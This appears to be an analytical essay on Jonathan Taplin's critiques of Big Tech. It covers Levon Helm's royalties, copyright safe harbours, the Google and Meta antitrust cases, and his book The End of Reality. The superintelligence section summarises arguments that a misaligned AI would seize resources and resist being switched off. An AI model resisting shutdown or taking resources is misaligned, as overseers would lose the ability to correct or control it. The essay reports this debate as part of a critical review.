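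Helm also lacked songwriting royalties, the income that survived file-sharing. No Depression's *Levon Helm* lists eight songs on *The Band* (1969) by Robertson alone, three by Robertson and Manuel, and one by Robertson and Helm. At two cents a song, split evenly between co-writers, Robertson earned 20 cents on each copy and Helm earned one. Helm believed that he and the others deserved more. He wrote in 1993 that publishing had been "the secret source of the real money" (quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Critical Mass*, 2017). Robertson answered in Jambands' *Robbie Robertson Details Publishing Dispute with Levon Helm in New Interview* (2020) that Helm did not write songs and that he had given Helm some credits out of friendship. Taplin agrees with Robertson, and remembers him going into his studio every morning while Helm slept in. If Taplin is right, Helm had no claim to more songwriting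 money, but in that case his poverty owed a good deal to how the industry divided its income well before the internet.

The best evidence against Taplin's version is an interview Helm gave the Dallas Observer. *The great divide*, published in 1999, gives his age as 58, so he was speaking before his birthday in late May, and Napster launched in June. Helm said he had never received a cheque for *The Last Waltz* or for the boxed set that Capitol Records released in 1994. He called Capitol thieves and said he could not afford a lawyer to sue. Simon explained that Warner charged the cost of the film against the album, which left him about $600 a year. Taplin has said that nobody who worked on the film made money from it, himself included. Helm was very angry and may have exaggerated, but he was plainly short of money, and already blaming record companies for it, before anyone could download his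 songs from Napster.

Helm was already ill when he gave the interview, most likely with the throat cancer that left him with large medical bills. A house fire also put him into debt and led to bankruptcy. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Levon Helm and The Band*, he started holding concerts at his home in 2004, they regularly sold out, and he came out of bankruptcy in 2007. He won three Grammys in his last years. He may still have been "basically broke" in 2012, because friends held a benefit after his death so that his widow could keep the house. Mitchell calculated that $150,000 a year since The Band broke up would have come to $4.2 million, and concluded that piracy couldn't be the only reason Helm was broke. That conclusion is right, although Taplin never said that the income was that high every year.

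The case holds up in part, because American AM and FM stations pay songwriters but not performers, so a drummer without writing credits depends on sales. Satellite and internet radio do pay performers, but until Congress changed the law in 2018, the federal royalty did not cover recordings made before February 1972, which include The Band's best-known albums. Helm died six years before that change.

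### The argument of the book

*Move Fast and Break Things*, published in April 2017, starts with ideology. The internet's pioneers came partly from the 1960s counterculture and hoped that computers would free people's minds. In Taplin's account, libertarians influenced by the novelist Ayn Rand took over from the 1980s onwards, and saw regulation, taxes and copyright as obstacles. He likes to quote Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, who said "Competition is for losers." The quote is good evidence of Thiel's views, but weaker evidence of what other technology leaders believed. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade, campaigned for Barack Obama. A platform would also have gained from having all the users whatever the politics of the people running it.

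The founders' companies then filled their sites without paying for most of the material. Users write Facebook's posts and upload YouTube's videos, some of which contain other people's music. A record shop that sold pirated discs would soon be taken to court, but YouTube mostly avoided this because of the copyright *safe harbour*, a legal rule that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

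The rule is in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A site that hosts users' files does not have to check them in advance. When a copyright owner sends a notice about a particular file, the site must remove it promptly. The site must also close the accounts of repeat offenders. It loses protection if it knows about an infringement and does nothing, or if it profits directly from one that it could control. *Do You Love Music?* (Currier, 2016) quotes Taplin's 2016 New York Times article, which describes this as immunity for any site that makes "a minimal effort". His description leaves out several conditions, but he is right about the main practical problem. A notice removes one copy, but another user can upload the same song a minute later, and the owner has to begin again. A month after his article, Taylor Swift, Paul McCartney and many others took the issue to Congress in an open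 letter, which Fortune (2016) took to be aimed mainly at YouTube.

People often confuse this rule with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects platforms against most other claims over users' posts, such as defamation. Section 230 does not require a site to remove anything when someone complains. It also excludes intellectual property, so repealing it would not help a musician whose album is on YouTube without permission. Taplin's own terms can add to the confusion. In *Articles*, on his website, he summarises a 2019 piece about abuse on 8chan and Reddit as a call to change "Safe Harbor Laws", although that kind of content falls mainly under Section 230.

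Robert Bork, a conservative jurist, persuaded American courts that antitrust law should apply only when consumers are harmed, usually by higher prices. Google and Facebook charge their users nothing, so for years they attracted little antitrust scrutiny. Taplin argues that their size and data make them close to *natural monopolies*, firms that can each serve a market more cheaply than several competitors could, so new rivals rarely survive. He adds that lobbying kept both political parties from acting.

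The last step is the movement of money from creators to platforms. The 2017 Guardian profile of Taplin quotes a fall in advertising revenue from $65.8 billion to $23.6 billion. The National's *Book review* makes clear that these figures cover only American newspapers, between 2000 and 2014, and not advertising as a whole, much of which had moved online. The same review has worldwide recorded-music revenue dropping from $27.3 billion to $10.4 billion. Home video fell less, from $21.6 billion in 2006 to $18 billion in 2014. Google took in $74 billion in 2015, but that doesn't mean it took the money from these industries. Platforms did take some of the lost revenue, but much of it disappeared. Newspapers lost much of their classified advertising to sites such as Craigslist, which charged little or nothing, and music sales had been falling for years when YouTube opened in 2005.

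### Taplin's remedies

Taplin wants music recordings that a platform has removed to stay down. The platform would keep a digital fingerprint of each one and block later uploads that match it. YouTube can already do this for owners who register their work. The difficulty is that the same recording can be legal in one video and illegal in another. Fortune (2016) cites a ruling about a 29-second clip of a child dancing to a Prince song. The judges held that anyone demanding a removal must first consider fair use, the right to use parts of a work for purposes such as comment. A filter can recognise the song but is bad at judging whether the use is fair. Stay-down would therefore need a quick appeal to a person, and it works best for complete albums, where fair use is seldom in dispute.

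Taplin would also stop the largest platforms from buying other companies. In the New York Times in April 2017, he called for Google to be broken up. A month later, in the interview *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* (Bernstein, 2017), he proposed regulating it as a natural monopoly, like the phone and electric companies. These two proposals are hard to reconcile. If one firm can run a search engine most cheaply, splitting it into several would be wasteful, and one of them would probably win again. The proposals are compatible only if the government regulates search and separates the businesses that Google bought, such as YouTube and the advertising company DoubleClick. Another of his models is the 1956 settlement that made AT&T license its patents for a nominal fee, which The Nation credits with helping to create about ten industries. He also suggested that musicians, authors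 and filmmakers form cooperatives to bargain with YouTube. These might need an exemption from antitrust law, which usually forbids independent sellers to agree on a price.

### Runciman's objections and other reviews

The political theorist David Runciman reviewed the book in the Guardian and found much of its evidence second-hand. Carl Miller similarly wrote in The National that Evgeny Morozov and Jaron Lanier had already covered much of the same material, and that parts of the book felt like a "grab-bag of general grievances". The criticism is fair for the chapters on Silicon Valley, where Taplin was never an insider. He could add his experience of royalties and of trying to license films, though his memories of The Band's income are less reliable than some of the published sources.

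Runciman also thought the book nostalgic, and The Nation compared its author to a baby-boomer father who doesn't understand his children's YouTube stars. Taplin does idealise the record business of 1969, as Helm's interview shows, but his argument doesn't depend on the past having been better. A musician whose songs will be on YouTube with or without permission is in a weak position to negotiate a price, however badly Capitol behaved in the 1970s.

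The most damaging charge against Taplin is that he presented the troubles of his friends and his own trade as a crisis of democracy. The Nation gives a good example. Taplin blamed Google for helping to defeat the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that would have let the authorities block whole websites over copyright claims, and he went easy on the film studios that wanted it. Yet by his own account those studios had conspired to destroy Intertainer. His best defence is that people with no stake in The Band, including two federal judges, have since reached similar conclusions about Google.

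### The Google and Meta cases and streaming income in 2026

In August 2024 a judge in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled against it over the tools that websites use to sell advertising space. The Virginia case is especially close to Taplin's argument, because newspapers depend on those tools. But both judges declined to break up the company. In a decision made public on 16 September 2026, Brinkema instead ordered changes in conduct that limit Google's ability to favour its own services over rival ones, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. The Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that both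 courts had left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government.

The search case is before an appeals court. The government wants a tougher remedy that would end Google's payments to Apple and other companies, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict overturned. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

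The Federal Trade Commission did worse against Meta, Facebook's parent company. It wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, the sort of acquisitions that Taplin would have blocked. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users. TikTok was barely known in the United States when Taplin's book appeared, so at least one rival has grown enormous in a market that he thought was closed. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, all three federal attempts to break up a large technology company have failed, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. Courts have accepted part of Taplin's criticism of Google, but none has yet ordered a breakup, his main remedy.

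The record business has recovered. Its trade body, IFPI, put worldwide revenue at $29.6 billion in 2024, most of it from streaming. That is more than the $27.3 billion of 2000, but only about 60 percent of it after inflation. Spotify says it paid the music industry over $11 billion in 2025. It has no fixed rate per stream, but common estimates put the average between a third and half of a cent, about the same as when Taplin was writing. Since 2024 it has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. At $0.0048 a stream, each would have earned less than $5.

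## The End of Reality and his views on AI

In *Move Fast and Break Things*, Taplin attacked technology companies for what they had already done to musicians and newspapers. *The End of Reality*, which came out in September 2023, is about what four of the industry's richest men want to do next. AI was a late addition, and the introduction has only a few sentences about ChatGPT, which appeared as the book was going to print. Taplin makes his fuller arguments about AI in an extract that Vanity Fair published on 22 August 2023 and in his articles and interviews from that autumn.

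### The Technocrats and their four projects

Taplin calls Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen "the Technocrats". Thiel is an investor, Musk runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later a venture capital firm. Taplin groups them because they invest in one another's companies and sit on one another's boards. He told Sheffield, in *As libertarianism has radicalized, some of Silicon Valley's biggest names are turning*, that they tend to be "much more kind of anarcho-libertarian" than many other leaders in Silicon Valley. The book is therefore better evidence about these four than about the industry as a whole.

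In *The End of Reality*, Taplin says he took the name from the technocracy movement. The American engineer Howard Scott founded that movement, not Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, whom Taplin credits with founding it in the 1930s. Haldeman, a chiropractor, helped lead its Canadian branch. Scott wanted engineers to run the economy and replace money with units of energy, which libertarians would reject. The critic Theodore Roszak is a better source for the name. *The Social Critic Who Predicted Big Tech's Dark Turn* (Richardson and Kramer, 2025) notes that Roszak coined the word "counterculture" and called its main opponent the technocracy.

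Taplin uses the term *techno-determinism* for the belief that technology's course is fixed and its leaders know where it is going. He thinks the public has accepted this belief and ignores facts that contradict it. He also blames social networks for a rise in public distrust, noting that 62 percent of Americans were dissatisfied with the country's direction in May 2009, compared with 87 percent when he was writing. But May 2009 was an unusually hopeful month, and Gallup's figure had been about 90 percent in October 2008, during the financial crisis, when Facebook was much smaller.

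He says the Technocrats are selling four projects:

- The *metaverse* is a virtual world that people enter through a headset. Taplin says Zuckerberg's business plan has users spending seven hours a day there, looking at advertisements.
- Cryptocurrency is, for Taplin, basically a pyramid scheme, in which early investors advertise their coins and sell them to latecomers. He notes that 2 percent of accounts hold 95 percent of all Bitcoin, although some of the largest accounts belong to exchanges that hold coins for millions of customers.
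- Musk wants to build a permanent settlement on Mars.
- *Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to exceed human limits such as ageing and intelligence. Taplin treats Thiel as its leader.

Taplin claims that these projects will need tens of trillions of dollars over two decades, most of it public money. His figures don't add up to that. He gives at least $10 trillion for Mars, $3 trillion for the metaverse and some billions for transhumanism, and he says the metaverse money will be private. So nearly all the public money is for Mars. Musk has put the cost of a Martian city at anywhere between $100 billion and $10 trillion, and Taplin uses the top of that range as his minimum. Over 20 years, $10 trillion comes to $500 billion a year, about 20 times NASA's 2023 budget.

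Taplin's claim that Musk's companies have relied on the government is better supported. NASA contracts were vital to SpaceX, and Tesla earned billions by selling emissions credits to other carmakers under government rules.

### Enhancement, work and ownership

Taplin's main objection to transhumanism is that only the rich could afford it. He asked Sheffield to imagine parents who learn that their embryo will be a poor athlete and score in the 65th percentile on a college entrance exam. A clinic offers to edit the embryo's genes to improve both for $2 million. A child's prospects would then depend on the parents' money even before birth. Taplin follows the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, arguing that equal rights depend on a human nature that everyone shares.

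Taplin said clinics could already make such a prediction, but they can only estimate some genetic risks. They can't raise the score by editing genes, because thousands of genes each have a tiny effect on it. Falling prices wouldn't fully answer Taplin. New technologies usually start expensive and get cheaper, as mobile phones did, but a family that bought an inherited advantage early could pass it on before anyone else could afford it.

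Taplin expects AI and robots to do most jobs while a large part of the population lives on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, and spends its days in the metaverse. In the Vanity Fair extract, he judges this future by three elements of a good life from the Greek philosopher Epicurus: good friends, the freedom to do meaningful work, and an examined life. A basic income replaces only the wages from a job. Epicurus's surviving writings do praise friendship, self-sufficiency and philosophy, but meaningful work is more of a modern interpretation. Epicurus might have welcomed a payment that freed people from dull jobs, though he would have liked it less if they had to depend on a government or a few companies for it.

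Some of Taplin's evidence about automation is poor. He points to an Amazon research facility with plans for warehouses run by five people and 5,000 robots, and treats the company's layoffs in late 2022 as a sign that robots could take over. Those layoffs were mainly in corporate jobs, not warehouses. He also compares the idle population to "the proles" in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but they are in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

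His third argument is that a few owners would decide for everyone. In The Daily Beast's *How the God Complex of 4 Billionaires Could Destroy Society*, he says Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, envisions a future in which the owners of AI have all the wealth, and Taplin objects to it. This is the best of Taplin's arguments about AI because it extends what he had said about Google. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can try, and those with the most customers can best afford the next one. But he picked the wrong people, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field and none of the four Technocrats runs any of them, although Musk co-founded OpenAI. Chinese companies also publish strong models that anyone can download, which makes a permanent monopoly less likely.

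### The case about superintelligence

*Superintelligence* is machine intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence. Taplin's case that it could be catastrophic comes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that a machine good enough at AI research could improve itself or design a better successor. Its abilities could then grow faster than people could check them. If its goals differed even slightly from ours, it would have reason to take resources that people need and to resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve its goals while off. It would have these reasons even if it didn't hate anyone. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI at about one in ten over the next century. Yudkowsky thinks that on the present course it would probably kill everyone.

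The extract also credits the mathematician I. J. Good with helping to coin the word "transhumanism". The biologist Julian Huxley, Aldous's brother, is usually credited with popularising it in a 1957 essay. Good contributed the first step of the argument about superintelligence in 1965, when he described an "intelligence explosion" in which an ultraintelligent machine designs still better machines.

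Taplin also cites a survey of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of this kind at the time, in 2022. Only about 17 percent of those invited replied, and half of those who did gave at least a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as an example. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but the 5 percent is not a measured risk. Such surveys measure what researchers believe, and there is no past record of such disasters to check their guesses against.

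Taplin's sources are awkward allies for an opponent of transhumanism. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Thiel, one of Taplin's four Technocrats, helped to fund Yudkowsky's research institute. Musk, another of the four, signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Taplin mentioned this letter to Sheffield as a warning from scientists. He dismissed the AI leaders' talks with senators about regulation as "shadow play". Musk gave him some grounds for suspicion by starting his own AI company within months of signing the letter.

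### Can AI be both hype and a danger?

In *The End of Reality*, Taplin writes that the Technocrats are selling a future of crypto fortunes, very long lives, and the metaverse or Mars, and he calls it a lie. In *Why this generation of billionaire tech barons is a danger* (October 2023), he put AI first on the same list and softened his verdict to "mostly hype". In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, he was sure that a chatbot would never produce a work of genius, because it only draws on what it has taken from the internet. In his view, AI as a creator of culture would lead to "mass mediocrity".

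Most of this is compatible with AI being dangerous. Technology that works poorly can do a lot of harm if people rely on it. Taplin told Sheffield that autonomous weapons, which Andreessen invests in, can't tell a man with a broom from a man with a rifle at 100 yards. A film studio might likewise replace writers with software that writes worse but costs less. An unrealistic plan can also bring its promoters money and power. *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), a law review article, makes this argument about space colonies and artificial general intelligence, which strike many observers as fantastical. It concludes that technology oligarchs are using such projects to try to define a human future that they alone control.

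Taplin's borrowed warning about superintelligence contradicts his claim that AI only recycles the internet, because a machine that could outwit humanity would have to invent and plan. He has to give up one of them, and the claim about originality is weaker. AI systems have since found new mathematical proofs, and borrowing doesn't rule out originality anyway. Bob Dylan, one of Taplin's two examples of genius, based the melody of "Blowin' in the Wind" on an old spiritual.

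### His remedies in 2023

Taplin called for Google to be broken up in 2017, but in 2023 he wrote that the solution was not necessarily new regulation of AI or social networks. He asked readers to join a resistance movement by avoiding crypto and the metaverse and locking their phones away for one day a week. He saw the same resistance in Hollywood's striking actors and writers, and in the 10,000 people who signed an Authors Guild letter asking AI companies to pay for the books they trained on. The strikes had the clearest results, as the writers' new contract that September stopped studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. The writers won these terms by bargaining together, as Taplin had earlier wanted musicians to do with YouTube.

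The book's larger remedy is regenerative economics, the idea that businesses should restore the natural resources they use. Taplin would pay for the change by giving up America's role as global policeman. The plan mostly covers climate and infrastructure, and doesn't address who should control AI or how to make it safe.

Taplin insists that he is not a Luddite, and says that AI reads mammograms better than people do. He also recommends 3D-printed houses for the homeless in Los Angeles, which was paying almost $600,000 for each new unit. He says a startup, ICON, had printed a 650-square-foot house in a day for $4,000. But that was the company's target price, and Taplin believed it despite criticising this sort of promise in others. The house ICON had shown was smaller and cost about $10,000, and neither figure includes land.

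### What the four men say they want

Taplin complains that Musk won't explain the purpose of going to Mars, but a few pages later he quotes the explanation: "Either we spread Earth to other planets, or we risk going extinct." Musk thinks of the settlement as insurance, which may be a poor use of money but isn't the same as abandoning Earth.

Thiel's best-known line, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible", comes from a 2009 essay. Taplin quotes it correctly in the book but told Sheffield that it was about democracy and capitalism. That version is close to Thiel's view, since he wrote in the same essay that "capitalist democracy" had become an oxymoron. The rest of the essay supports Taplin's argument better than the famous line does, because Thiel told libertarians to look for an escape from politics through cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea. This is close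 to what Taplin accuses all four men of wanting.

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023, a month after the book appeared. He did not mention Taplin, but he answered several of the same charges. He wrote that new technology creates work and raises wages, and that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, a figure from the economist William Nordhaus. He thinks AI will save lives, so slowing it down will lead to deaths. He also rejected universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Only weeks earlier, Taplin had told Sheffield that Andreessen obviously wanted such an income, though the two men agree on the value of work.

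Andreessen's figure describes past inventions, and it might not hold for a technology that can replace most workers. He also dismissed existential risk as part of a campaign against technology, without answering the arguments that the risk is real. His list of "patron saints" included Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later helped write the first Fascist manifesto. Taplin has said that he does not call the four men fascists but thinks they are creating the conditions for fascism, and Marinetti's place on the list gives that claim some support.

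Reviewers have accepted much of Taplin's account. Publishers Weekly's *The End of Reality* called the book a "vigorous polemic". Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* also finds the ideas of Musk, Thiel and Andreessen self-serving and hypocritical, but concludes that their vision is not entirely in bad faith. That is fairer than calling the whole vision a sales pitch. In KCRW's *The Four Billionaires Who Want to Control the Universe*, host Robert Scheer asked what was new about any of this in capitalism. Taplin's best answer is that Rockefeller controlled oil but did not control the place where people argued about him.

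### His statements since 2025

*Jonathan Taplin on our new Trumpian oligarchy* (Rupar and Benson, 2025) is an interview published on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. In it, Taplin explained the billionaires' support for Trump as "Fear. Just craven lack of courage." He pointed out that Zuckerberg faced an antitrust suit, and that Musk had trouble with two federal regulators and wanted approval for a fleet of taxis. In the book he had described Trump and the Republicans as the Technocrats' supplicants, but now the billionaires were the ones begging. Fear is a good explanation for Zuckerberg, but less so for Musk, who had spent more than $250 million on the election. The government still took Meta to trial that April, but later lost the case.

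Taplin discussed his Rolling Stone essay "Who Killed the Counterculture?" with Scheer in ScheerPost's *Techno-Authoritarianism and the Death of Counterculture* (2 March 2026). He said American artists from Thoreau to Dylan had usually opposed reactionary politics, and asked where today's young artists were. He blamed the loss of income he had described in 2017, which he said had made artists dependent on advertisers. He added that AI companies take in every film, song and photograph while artists get nothing.

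That last claim was too strong by then, because Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and record companies had begun to license music to AI firms. But the settlement was about how Anthropic got the books. It set no general fee for training on them, and most artists still received nothing. The safe harbour doesn't cover training, because an AI company that copies songs to train a model does the copying itself, so it has to argue that this is fair use.

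Taplin also told Scheer that AI would eliminate millions of jobs. He described public relations firms going from 120 employees to ten, eight to find clients and two to run the AI. He proposed a 2 percent tax on the net worth of the major technology companies, to build a fund that would pay every American a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil money. Altman had suggested a very similar plan in 2021, with a 2.5 percent annual tax on large companies and land. For every $10 trillion of company value, Taplin's tax would raise $200 billion a year, or a little under $600 for each American. A fund that paid out only its investment returns would pay much less at first. The dividend would give people a share in AI's profits, but it couldn't replace their wages.

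### How his expectations have turned out

Taplin was right that the metaverse was mostly hype. Meta's virtual-reality division lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025, and few people spend seven hours a day in a headset. But that failure also makes his warning about a population living in the metaverse look exaggerated, and Meta's shareholders, not taxpayers, bore the losses. He was wrong about Bitcoin, which he told Sheffield in 2023 had "never come back" from its crash. It passed its old record in March 2024 and reached $100,000 that December.

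His political forecasts were more accurate. He warned in the book that Trump's associates, some of them working with Thiel, planned to dismiss much of the federal bureaucracy in a second term. In 2025 Musk led a large part of that effort from inside the government. J. D. Vance, whose Senate campaign Thiel had financed, was vice president by then.

AI has turned out to be much more than hype. It now does a large share of the programming at the leading AI companies, which supports Taplin's concern about work, although most people still have jobs and no country has replaced wages with a basic income. Superintelligence has not caused a catastrophe, but nobody confidently expected one by 2026, so this is weak evidence about the long-term risk. Taplin also rejects the idea that the outcome is fixed, and the writer Cory Doctorow agrees, according to *AI doomerism is misplaced* (Farah, 2026).

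His prediction of mass mediocrity has partly come true in music. By November 2025 the streaming service Deezer was receiving about 50,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day, a third of all its new music, but these tracks made up only about half a percent of what people played.
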